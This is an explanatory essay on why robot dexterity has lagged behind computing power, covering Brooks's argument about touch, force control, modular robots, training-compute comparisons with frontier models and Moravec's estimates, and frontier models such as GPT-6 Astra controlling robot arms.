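| Speech | Cutting the sound into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and measuring the strength of different pitches in each | Telephone engineers' work on what a listener needs to hear |
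| Images | Arranging the camera's stream of numbers as a grid and looking for the same small patterns everywhere in it | Studies of the visual brain in cats and monkeys |
| Language | Splitting text into about 50,000 tokens and turning each into a long list of numbers | Writing, which already lets people communicate across time and distance |

Engineers have long known how to record a voice or a scene so that someone far away can understand it, but they have no comparable way to record a touch, send it and play it back. They therefore don't know which parts of the touch signal matter. Brooks concludes that developers who train robots on more and more video of hands are collecting the wrong data.

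Language is the weakest of Brooks's three examples. A program chooses the tokens mostly by counting which groups of letters occur often, so human design plays a smaller part. Brooks also acknowledges that researchers had expected a machine to need experience of the physical world before it could master language, and that language models did not need it. Researchers who expect robots to need touch could be wrong in the same way.

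His evidence that people need touch is much better. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension.

Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. When she tried again with numbed fingertips, she fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and needed about four times as long.

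She did light the match, though. She could still see, and she could feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. She had also relied on touch all her life and had just lost it, whereas a robot could learn from the start to work without it. One reader of the essay pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and falls short of what factory work or nursing requires. He added that nobody without touch can pick the right object out of a bag they can't see into. That example is convincing, but it covers only chores where the objects are hidden, and most dishes are in plain view.

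Brooks also thinks developers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. The usual program learns a policy, a rule that turns current sensor readings into the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan of subtasks and use touch to adjust it as they go. He presents this as a research question and has no working system to support it.

### His forecasts

Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them himself every year. In 2025 he added the prediction about dexterity up to 2036, and *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* reviews it along with the older ones.

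| Forecast | Made in | Date | His view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2018 | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hoped | Open; progress "very slow" |
| A robot can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | 2018 | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030, affordable one not before 2035 | No demonstration yet |
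| A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2018 | Not before 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| A robot carries parcels from the van to inside the front door | 2018 | In service not before 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| First profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity | 2025 | More than ten years away | Open |
| Robot dexterity in real use stays "pathetic" compared with human hands | 2025 | Beyond 2036 | Open |

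In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counted the forecasts about elderly people and parcels as correct 18 months early, because he had seen no real progress toward either. His record is better than Moravec's, but most of his forecasts are that something will not happen before a given date. These come true if robotics progresses slowly for any reason, so they can't show that touch is the reason.

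Brooks's ten-year figure rests on a general rule about new techniques, not on touch. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), he has long held that a new technique rarely gets from a laboratory demonstration into a working robot in less than ten years. By that rule, a perfect robot hand unveiled tomorrow would still not be in general use before 2036. His forecast of profitable use could be proved wrong much sooner, because GXO expects a return on its humanoids within a couple of years. However, Brooks might not accept that moving totes takes even minimal dexterity.

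### Controlling force

Dexterity also depends on how hard the robot pushes. Roboticists have had a method for this for more than 40 years, which Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains with the example of an arm writing on a whiteboard. The program makes the arm behave as if an imaginary spring and shock absorber connected it to its target:

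F = k(x₀ − x) − bv

Here F is the force the arm applies, x is its position, x₀ is the target position and v is its speed. The constant k sets the stiffness of the spring, and b sets the strength of the shock absorber. Suppose the program places the board a centimetre further away than it is. With a stiff spring of 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm pushes with 100 newtons, about the weight of a ten-kilogram sack, and crushes the pen. With a soft spring of 100 newtons per metre, it pushes with 1 newton, and the pen writes. A good program makes the spring soft in the direction of the board and stiff along its surface, so that the letters come out straight.

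Someone has to choose those settings for each task, which is manageable for a pen and a board but not for everything in a kitchen. Recordings of people don't supply the settings, because they contain positions but hardly any forces. A vision-language-action model therefore learns mainly to move from one pose to the next.

A robot can partly make up for a missing sense of touch by moving slowly. The energy of a moving hand grows with the square of its speed, so a hand moving at a quarter of the speed touches things with a sixteenth of the energy, and small errors do less damage. According to Quanta Magazine, this is part of the reason Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves much more slowly when it handles car parts than when it touches only the floor.

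The roboticists who spoke to Quanta Magazine disagreed about how much robots need to sense force. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, said that no useful autonomous humanoid will control only its position. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team had been surprised how far robots could get without sensing force, though she also expects them to need more than position data eventually. Robots can sense force without skin like a person's. In some newer electric motors, the current is closely proportional to the force, so the motor can serve as a force sensor. But it can't detect an object slipping between two fingertips nearly as well as skin can.

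### Robots built from modules

Goldberg thinks robots can do useful work now if their makers go back to older methods, such as model-based engineering. Engineers using this method build a robot's software from explicit geometry and physics, in modules they can test separately. In a typical sorting robot, one module finds the parcel in the camera image, another chooses where to grip it, and others calculate the joint angles and a path that avoids collisions.

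The joint angles show why this can be so reliable. For a flat arm with two links of lengths L₁ and L₂, the position of the gripper is:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

The program takes the gripper's target position and solves for the angles θ₁ and θ₂. It needs no training data, and its answer is correct for every point the arm can reach. A single learned model must learn the same relationship from thousands of examples, and learns it only approximately. When a modular robot drops a parcel, engineers can also look for the module that failed and repair it without changing the others.

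Ambi Robotics combines such modules with learning. With 22 years of recordings to learn from, its parcel sorters drop fewer than 1% of packages. General robot models rarely get near that rate without a lot of practice on the specific task.

Parcels are well suited to this approach because six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, describe where a rigid box is. A crumpled towel can't be described by any short list of numbers, so it is hard to decide what information the module that finds the towel should pass to the one that grips it. Warehouses can also avoid the problem of dexterity by using suction. Brooks notes that suction grippers have improved far more than robot fingers since 2018, partly because the soft cup adapts to the surface by itself. Packaging companies have helped by making their bags from plastics that suction won't tear.

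Goldberg co-founded Ambi and is its chief scientist, according to the notice for his MIT talk *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (2025), so he is recommending his own company's approach. But he also expects learned systems to eventually overtake model-based ones and produce general-purpose robots. He sees the modules as a way to get robots working, so that they can collect data and take on related jobs. Ambi has already expanded from sorting packages to stacking them, though both jobs are still far from household work such as cooking.

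Many of the modules are decades old, so they can't be what robots were missing in 1999. Ordinary industrial robots show what these modules can do without much learning. According to Understanding AI, almost every humanoid now at work does a job that is too varied for conventional automation but not for current AI. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, the publication saw a Galbot robot take about 40 seconds to move each box from shelf to chute. The robot needed about five minutes of training for every new product.

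### What changed after 2018

Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models in 2023, five years after OpenAI's robot hand first turned its block. Parada told Quanta Magazine that if someone says "I'm thirsty", such a model can work out that the robot should fetch a drink, an instruction programmers previously had to spell out.

Developers also began using models that predict short sequences of movements instead of one movement at a time. Suppose a robot takes 10 seconds to pick up a cup and receives 50 commands a second. A model that predicts single commands must make 500 predictions, so errors have many chances to accumulate. A model that predicts 50 commands at once makes only 10 predictions, and the movement is smoother. But if the cup slips, the robot may not react for up to a second unless the model makes a new prediction partway through.

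A third change was to add reinforcement learning after imitation. Imitation gives the robot enough skill to succeed some of the time, so it no longer has to discover everything through random movements. *A VLA that Learns from Experience* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that develops robot foundation models, compares the process to learning to assemble boxes, where a teacher demonstrates, then corrects mistakes, then leaves the learner to practise.

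These methods depended on fast computers to different degrees.

| Method | When robots began to use it | What it needed | Could it have come earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 2023 | A large model trained on pictures and text | By a few years at most |
| Predicting short sequences | Widely from 2023 | Good demonstrations and a modest computer | Probably |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | Large robot models from about 2025 | A model that already succeeds sometimes, and many robot-hours | The recipe yes, the starting model no |

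The large models were the least likely to have come earlier. OpenAI's biggest language model of 2019, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, and Generalist later found that a robot model with one billion soon stopped improving as its data grew. But ACT, the method that did most to popularise predicting sequences of actions, works without large-scale training, so researchers could probably have used it on the computers of 2018 if they had thought of it. Training by imitation and then by reinforcement was already known in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games of Go before improving by playing against itself.

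In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks uses the history of neural networks to argue that ideas take decades to mature. Researchers had the standard artificial neuron by 1960, but networks did not become the leading method for labelling images until 2012. The same dates could also support Moravec's case. Many of the ideas were in print by the 1980s, but the networks that succeeded in 2012 ran on graphics chips that nobody had in 1980, so some of the delay that Brooks attributes to research was time spent waiting for faster computers.

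Walking robots also needed better motors. Sangbae Kim, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that people had tried reinforcement learning on robots long before it worked, but that a robot with conventional motors "just breaks" when it makes a mistake. The electric motors he pioneered yield like a spring when hit, and they became cheaper over the following decade.

Researchers still disagree about whether they have the right methods. Frank Park, co-author of the textbook *Modern Robotics*, told Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models are "doomed to fail" and that robots should learn force and acceleration from the beginning. Russ Tedrake of MIT favours larger models and more data. Generalist builds its robot models from scratch, while Physical Intelligence starts from a model already trained on pictures and text, according to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL)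 #2*. Both companies have impressive results, so neither starting point is clearly what was missing.

### Peanut butter without touch

In September 2025 Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks at Robust.AI, published 15 household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. They included spreading peanut butter, using a key and turning a sock inside out. In his essay that month, Brooks praised the list as very insightful.

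Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported that its robots had done most of Holson's tasks with two-fingered grippers and cameras, but no force sensors. Understanding AI counts 10 completed tasks and Scientific American 11, presumably because the robot peeled an orange with a tool that the rules did not allow. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new training data. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026) quotes Holson saying he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He had thought home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

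His explanation is that a camera on the wrist lets the robot judge force by sight. When the gripper squeezes something, its rubber fingers bend and the object deforms. The knife also bends when it presses on the bread, and the bread sinks. So force matters, as Brooks argued, but for some tasks a robot can judge it without touch sensors. This works only where the camera has a clear view, so it wouldn't help with keys at the bottom of a bag.

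The robots were also far less dexterous than people. They succeeded 52% of the time on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail. In January 2026 he published a harder list of tasks, which includes hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. By late summer Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

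Physical Intelligence trained its robots on teleoperated examples, whereas Brooks mainly criticized training on video of people. Zheng and colleagues' experiment at Nvidia is a more direct test of his claim. More video of hands did improve dexterity, more than doubling the robot's score, but the robot also needed some teleoperated examples and still often failed.

Neither experiment shows how much touch would add. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same robot on the same examples twice, once with its touch sensors connected and once without. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built equipment that could supply the examples. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies their finger movements and records what its touch sensors detect, while the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Holson says touch sensors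 are still much worse, more expensive and more delicate than cameras, which helps explain why companies have tried so hard to do without them.

### When a person takes the controls

Teleoperation helps show whether a robot is limited by its body or its software. If a person can do a chore through the robot's own cameras and hands, the body is good enough and the software is lacking. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event. Understanding AI concludes that people were almost certainly controlling them because the robots' software could not do the job. Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware in general is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in charge.

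Most teleoperators manage without touch feedback, which is a problem for the view that touch is essential. They rely on vision and a lifetime's knowledge of how objects behave. Part of that knowledge came from touch, so a robot might still need touch to learn a chore that it could later do by sight.

A failure under human control is harder to interpret, since the fault may lie in the headset, a delay in the connection or the operator's lack of practice. Any of these could explain why 1X's NEO was so slow at folding clothes in its trial for journalists. Other failures clearly come from the body:

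| Task | What happened | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Serving drinks with Optimus | A person could do it by remote control; the software could not | Software |
| Folding a garment with NEO | Two minutes, with a person in control | Body or controls |
| Turning a shirt sleeve the right way out | Physical Intelligence's gripper is too wide to fit inside | Body |
| Peeling an orange | Impossible with the same gripper; possible with a tool | Body |
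| Carrying a box with Unitree's G1 | Works for 5 to 15 minutes, then rests for 10 because the motors get hot | Body |

Even with the best software, a G1 on that schedule would work between a third and three-fifths of the time. Some hardware limits are easy to fix. Physical Intelligence plans a narrower gripper for its next robot, and a company can buy better motors. It is much harder to build a hand that has close to 1,000 sensors in each fingertip and can withstand years of washing dishes.

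## Whether computing power was in fact abundant for robots

Anyone who blames slow progress on missing data, slow trials or poor touch sensing assumes that robots already had enough computing power. If they did not, their failure is weak evidence against the claim that capable software follows cheap computing hardware, because robots did not yet have that hardware.

Robots can be short of computing power in three ways. Researchers may be unable to afford fast computers. They may have fast computers but make little use of them to train robot models. Or they may train a large model that needs more computing power than a robot can carry. These limits eased at different times.

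### How much went into training

The best measurements are of training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI collected estimates for 26 robot manipulation models that had been tested at least once on a real robot. It fitted one trend to the 14 that were among the five largest when they appeared, and another to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which learn mainly from text, images and code. On 6 August 2025, the trend for frontier models was about 100 times as high as the trend for manipulation models.

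| Model | Type | Date | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block-turning hand | Robot | August 2018 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | Language | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand | Robot | October 2019 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 | Language | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | Language | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Google's RT-2 | Robot | July 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.5 | Robot | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² |
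| Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5 | Robot | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Language | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Most individual robot models were further behind than the trend suggests. Grok 4 used about 860 times as much training compute as GR00T-N1.5 and about 8,000 times as much as π0.5. The robot trend is also very uncertain. Its 90% confidence interval for the start of August 2025 runs from 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of about 20.

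Both trends rise four- or fivefold a year, so the hundredfold gap between them amounts to about three years of growth. By this measure, the largest robot models of August 2025 were where frontier models had been in the autumn of 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Even that comparison overstates the computing devoted to robotics, because most of the training it counts had nothing to do with robots. Epoch AI includes all past training of any parameters that affect what the robot does. RT-2's total therefore includes the training of the image-and-text model that Google built it from, and of the two older models inside that one. Only about 1 × 10²³ of GR00T-N1.5's 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP went into training specific to robots, the most of any of the ten models for which Epoch AI separated out that training. Grok 4 used 5,000 times that robot-specific amount. The estimates for π0.5 and its predecessor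 π0 are identical, so π0.5 probably inherited most of its training too.

Under this rule, Google's 2022 robot system PaLM-SayCan has a total of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any later robot in the study and as much as Google's largest language model of the time. The system used that language model, unchanged, to choose which skill the robot should try next, but the model did not move the arm. Epoch AI treats the system as an outlier.

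The totals leave out the computing power used for simulation and for generating training data. This omission matters a lot for OpenAI's robot hands, because OpenAI used thousands of processor cores solely to simulate them. It also matters for Nvidia, which used its Cosmos world models to produce training data for GR00T-N1. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times GR00T-N1.5's total.

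Epoch AI also left out many models, including important ones such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate their training compute to within a factor of about 30. It searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger training runs, though companies don't have to announce them.

### Could the laboratories have used more?

Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta or Microsoft had a part in all 14 models on the robot trend. These companies had far more computing power than they gave to robots. Epoch AI infers that they could not have used much more of it effectively for robots, probably because robot data was scarce and robot hardware was limited.

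A rough calculation supports this. For models of this kind, training compute is approximately:

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, describe robot models that take in a few camera frames a second and turn each one into tens or a few hundred tokens. Suppose a model takes in three frames a second at 100 tokens each. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings then come to:

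500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 300 tokens = 5.4 × 10¹¹ tokens

One pass through them with a seven-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (5.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

To use as much computing power as Grok 4 did, Generalist would have to run its model through every recording about 22,000 times, or build a model with about 150 trillion parameters. Neither makes sense, and Generalist had even less data in August 2025.

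Still, the behaviour of large companies is weak evidence of what would have worked. A company that can earn billions from a chatbot has a reason to train chatbots even if a bigger robot model would also perform better. Epoch AI says the gap is unlikely to reflect a lack of willingness, but its figures don't show whether a company has no use for more computing power in robotics or a more profitable use for it elsewhere. It bases its view that data is the constraint on correspondence with robotics experts and public commentary, not on the compute figures. Start-ups such as Physical Intelligence and Figure are a different case, since they don't train frontier models and may have had less to spend.

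A defender of the hardware view can argue that nobody has given robots the computing power that made language models work. π0.5 was trained with a fifth of the compute used for GPT-3, and GPT-3 was not a reliable assistant. GR00T-N1.5 was trained with about a thirty-sixth of the compute used for GPT-4. On this account, robots in 2025 were at the stage language models had reached around 2020, and it was too early to call them a disappointment.

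Some evidence suggests that robots benefit from more computing power. OpenAI's robot hand improved greatly with more simulated practice, and Generalist's larger models kept improving past the point where its small one stopped. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter Nvidia model that predicts video of what will happen next, led RoboArena in September 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. It is large for a robot model, but it also works differently from most of its rivals, so its size may not explain its lead.

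Epoch AI's reading is much better supported for models that learn from recordings of movement, because there were too few recordings to make full use of a frontier-sized computer. The defender's reading is more plausible for simulation and for models that learn from video. Developers can use almost unlimited computing power for both, and when Epoch AI did its count, nobody had yet tried either for robots on the scale of Grok 4.

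### Larger clusters in 2026

Robot companies may since have closed much of the gap. Huang Zhonghuang, an analyst at a Chinese brokerage, said in November 2026 that companies outside China were using clusters of nearly 100,000 chips to develop robot models, as 郑 reports. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of its time on useful work, a month on such a cluster comes to:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

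That is a fifth of Grok 4's training and about 70 times the largest total in Epoch AI's study apart from Google's 2022 systems. But Huang named no company, and a company may not use a whole cluster for one training run. Chiam and colleagues put most leading robot models of 2026 at between 5 and 14 billion parameters. By the same rule as before, a 14-billion-parameter model would need over a billion hours of recordings to use 10²⁶ FLOP in one pass. If the clusters exist, companies must be using most of that computing power for simulation, world models and many smaller experiments.

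These uses are harder to run efficiently than ordinary training. Shang Mingdong, a co-founder of the Chinese cloud company DataCanvas, told Zheng (郑) that clusters training language models could be busy more than 90% of the time. Robot development alternates between simulation, training and testing, and each stage can leave processors idle while they wait for data from the previous stage. Shang's company sells software to reduce this idle time.

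In China the shortage is more basic. Tang Ziyang, a vice-president of the humanoid maker Noetix, said that the Nvidia chips needed to train world models were scarce and expensive. Another of 郑's sources estimated China's total computing power for physical-world AI at 178 exaflops, or 1.78 × 10²⁰ operations a second, with more than 80% of it going to cars. That leaves less than 36 exaflops for robots. At 40% utilization, this would give all the country's robot companies combined about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, less than a tenth of what was used to train Grok 4.

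### What a robot can carry

Developers of a language model can build the model first and find the computers to run it afterwards. Chiam and colleagues point out that robot developers usually have to work out first what computer the robot can carry and they can afford, then design a model to fit it.

Battery power is one limit on a robot's computing. A humanoid's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, and the robot draws a few hundred watts in normal motion. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, the leading computer for robots, draws 40 to 130 watts. One of Nvidia's current data-centre chips draws 1,200 to 1,400 watts and needs liquid cooling. By the figures Chiam and colleagues give, such a chip would drain the battery in about an hour and a half if the robot stood still, although they write that it would take minutes. The robot would also have to carry the cooling system.

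A computer that stays within that limit is much slower. Thor has about a tenth of the computing power of a B200, a data-centre chip, and a fourteenth that of the newer B300. DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to make about seven predictions a second. On a Thor, with roughly a twentieth of their combined computing power, it would make about one every three seconds.

A robot can get around this by connecting to a computer elsewhere, but the connection adds delay. Many systems therefore have two layers. A large model looks at the scene and updates the plan a few times a second, while a small one sends commands to the motors hundreds of times a second. The large model can run in another building because the robot can follow the last plan until the next arrives. The small one has to stay on the robot, since even a brief network fault could leave the motors without commands.

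Companies differ on where to run their models. Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot, while Physical Intelligence runs π0.7, a five-billion-parameter model, on one H100 data-centre chip away from the robot. Chiam and colleagues found that a single B300 chip could serve seven robots with a sped-up version of DreamZero. Each response supplied the next 1.6 seconds of movement, and 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds. However, they assumed a network delay of only 10 milliseconds, which requires the chip to be near the robots, and they did not test whether the faster version performed its tasks as well as the original.

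On-board limits therefore matter a great deal for a product, especially one that has to work where the connection is poor. But they can't explain why robots fail in laboratories, where researchers can connect a robot to a computer of any size. Slow computing also doesn't always make a robot useless. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that a household robot could be five times slower than a person and still be worth having if it worked while its owner was out.

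### Measuring robots against Moravec's brain

Moravec's estimate for the human brain, which he reached by scaling up from the retina, was 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, π0.5's training equals:

(6.1 × 10²²) / 10¹⁴ = 6.1 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 19 years

By Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing speed, training π0.5 took about as much computation as a brain performs between birth and adulthood. Training GR00T-N1.5 took about 180 years of brain computation, and training Grok 4 took about 160,000 years.

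The conversion is very crude. One of Moravec's instructions is a step such as adding two ten-digit numbers, whereas an AI chip gets its speed from multiplying short, imprecise numbers in huge batches. Grace (2015), comparing hardware prices with Moravec's forecasts, equated 2.3 million MIPS with about a trillion floating-point operations a second. That conversion cuts Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed by more than half, to 4.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. Estimates of the brain's speed vary far more. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, multiplied 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by 1 to 100 signals a second to get a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶.

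| Estimate of the brain | Operations a second | π0.5's training equals |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's earlier figure | 10¹³ | 190 years |
| Moravec, 1998, with Grace's conversion | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 45 years |
| Moravec, 1998, one instruction as one FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 19 years |
| Moravec's 2003 figure for a humanlike robot | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6 years |
| Erdil's highest figure | 10¹⁶ | 10 weeks |

A deeper problem with the comparison is that Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to run a finished program that people had written efficiently. He did not estimate how much computation it takes to find such a program by training, and there is no reason that amount should equal one human childhood's worth.

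Erdil gives a reason to expect it to be much more. In 30 years, or about a billion seconds, a person's brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations. Training a frontier model takes more operations than that and far more data, yet people are better at many things. He concludes that the brain must learn by better methods. He also argues that people can't inherit most of what they know, because the brain's connections hold about 100 terabytes of information and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte. Evolution would then have supplied the brain's design and its way of learning, while experience supplied the rest.

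If Erdil is right, 19 brain-years of training may be far too little for a robot with inferior learning methods. Robots would then have been short of computing power, as the hardware view holds. But the shortage would depend on those methods, so better ones would remove it without faster computers.

### How long the lag has been

The delay between sufficient hardware and capable robots ranges from about a year to 17 years, depending on which kind of computing power it is measured from. The most important of Moravec's thresholds are 20,000 MIPS, his highest figure for a robot that does simple chores, and 100 million MIPS, his figure for a human brain.

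| Computing power | Threshold | Date passed | Years until late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary desktop computer | 20,000 MIPS | About 2009 | 17 |
| A well-funded laboratory's training run | 100 million MIPS | 2018 at the latest | 8 |
| $1,000 worth of hardware | 100 million MIPS | About 2020 to 2022 | 4 to 6 |
| A robot model's whole training, including what it inherited | 19 years of a human brain | 2022 or 2023 | 3 to 4 |
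| Training specific to robots | 19 years of a human brain | 2025 | 1 |
| A computer on the robot | 100 million MIPS | 2025 | 1 |

The laboratory date comes from OpenAI's block-turning hand. If Epoch AI's estimate of the training computation refers to the roughly 50-hour run OpenAI described, the computers averaged 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, 12 times Moravec's figure for the brain. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the average would still exceed Moravec's figure.

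Grace found that, by Moravec's graph, $1,000 of hardware would buy about 2.3 million MIPS in 2015, while her own estimate of the price per MIPS was three times as high. If prices then halved every year, as Moravec expected, $1,000 would have bought 100 million MIPS in late 2020 by his graph and in 2022 by her estimate. Whether home computers have met his 1998 forecast depends on what counts as meeting it, because only graphics chips reach such speeds, and only on arithmetic they can do in large batches.

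The date in the fourth row depends on how one counts inherited training. It is 2022 if a language model that only picks the next skill counts as part of the robot, and March 2023, when Google introduced PaLM-E, if it doesn't. Thor was the first on-board computer to pass the mark. A B200 does roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a tenth of that is about 200 million MIPS.

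Moravec's forecast of robots for simple chores belongs with the first row. He expected people to write the programs, so his forecast did not depend on training compute, and a person-sized robot could have carried a 2009 laptop. The seventeen-year delay is long and still growing.

His forecast of robots with human abilities is not due until about 2040. The hardware view will become much harder to defend before then if robots still can't do chores reliably after ten years of brain-scale computing. That period ends in 2028 for well-funded laboratories and in 2035 for computers on the robot.

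The length of the delay also depends on which robot counts as the first capable one. Rivière and Denain class picking up objects of varying weight and fragility as a task that robots already do commercially, citing Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets. Vulcan was still officially in testing in 2025, so for that skill the delay from 2009 was about 16 years. They found that laundry folding and tidying were the household chores closest to real use, though neither had reached it.

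Only a few companies in the world can pay to train a model on the scale of a frontier model, so a theory that robots need that much training is no longer about cheap hardware. Under that theory, the delay would start only when a robot model got that much training, rather than at any date in the table. The delay would then be close to zero, because no robot model is known to have had that much.

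## Whether general AI models can run robots

Since 2026, developers have also been able to give a robot the computing power of a frontier model by letting the model itself control the robot. Epoch AI counts inherited training, so by its rule such a robot has as much training compute as the best chatbots. If a shortage of training compute has held robots back, these robots should be unusually capable, even though their models learned mostly from text, images and code.

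### From choosing skills to moving the arm

Google's PaLM-SayCan, introduced in April 2022, used a language model only to plan. The robot already had a set of learned skills, and for each one the system multiplied two estimates:

score = (chance that the skill helps with the request) × (chance that the skill works from here)

The language model made the first estimate, and a separate network trained on robot experience made the second. The robot carried out the highest-scoring skill, then the system scored the skills again for the next step. To clean up a spill, for example, the robot might fetch a rag and then go to the spill. The language model contributed general knowledge but did not improve the robot's grip on the rag. One example of that knowledge, from the Understanding Robots newsletter article *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, is that a placemat makes a poor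 rag.

In 2023 Google introduced RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. Google used 130,000 demonstrations to train it to control robots. Given a camera image and an instruction, it produced numbers for the position and rotation of the gripper. Its earlier training on pictures and text helped it recognise objects and follow instructions that were not in the demonstrations, but it moved only in the ways the demonstrations had taught it.

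RT-2 was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Developers have since made such models smaller. Physical Intelligence's π0, with 3.3 billion parameters, computes a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. Estimates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra run to trillions of parameters. The smaller models are fast enough to control an arm, but they have much less of the general knowledge that attracted roboticists to language models.

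A frontier model can write a control program, run it, look at the result and correct the program. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 do this with a four-legged robot. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot, typed the first request and approved commands, and Claude did the rest. It completed four tasks, such as getting the camera to work, in 9 minutes 35 seconds, according to OKDiario's *La ciencia asegura que la IA se acerca demasiado rápido*. A year earlier, a team of Anthropic employees with no robotics background had needed 361 minutes for the same tasks, and another team with help from an older Claude had needed 181 minutes.

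Claude then failed to push a beach ball accurately back to its starting point. That takes closed-loop control, which means watching where the ball has rolled, adjusting the next push and repeating this many times. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this control.

The model can also control the robot directly, by taking in each new camera image and outputting where the gripper should go next. In July 2026 general models were still very bad at this. Anthropic tested several on LIBERO, a well-known set of tasks for a simulated arm. Understanding Robots reports that the best, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, while the vision-language-action model MolmoAct scored 86%. Frontier models as large as Grok 4 had existed for a year by then, so training compute on that scale had not been enough to teach a general model to control an arm.

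### Astra on real robot arms

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at the company, connected the model to a cheap robot arm and paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. After five rounds it produced a surprisingly good painting. Other people soon posted videos of Astra slicing cucumbers and moving blocks. These videos are weak evidence of reliability, since people tend to post their successes.

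Robocurve, an independent company that evaluates robot models, tested how often models could place a block in a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. In an earlier, harder test in August, a piece of paper covered the bowl. Claude Opus 5 completed that task without special training, but took seven minutes, compared with about seven seconds for a specialist model.

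In a later experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real arms. With the original controls, the arms spent much of their time waiting for the model's next response. Robocurve then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to develop controls that let Astra change the speed of a movement and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results:

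| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of AI processing per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Both tests used the same model, so most of the original delay and cost came from how Robocurve had connected it to the arms. Ten attempts are still a short test, because a robot that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

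Astra also costs more than a person operating the robot remotely. Tech Times cited an all-inclusive rate of $118 an hour for teleoperation, or about $8 for four minutes. Astra's processing alone cost more than 1.5 times as much, even with the new controls.

### Fable 5.2 on RoboDojo

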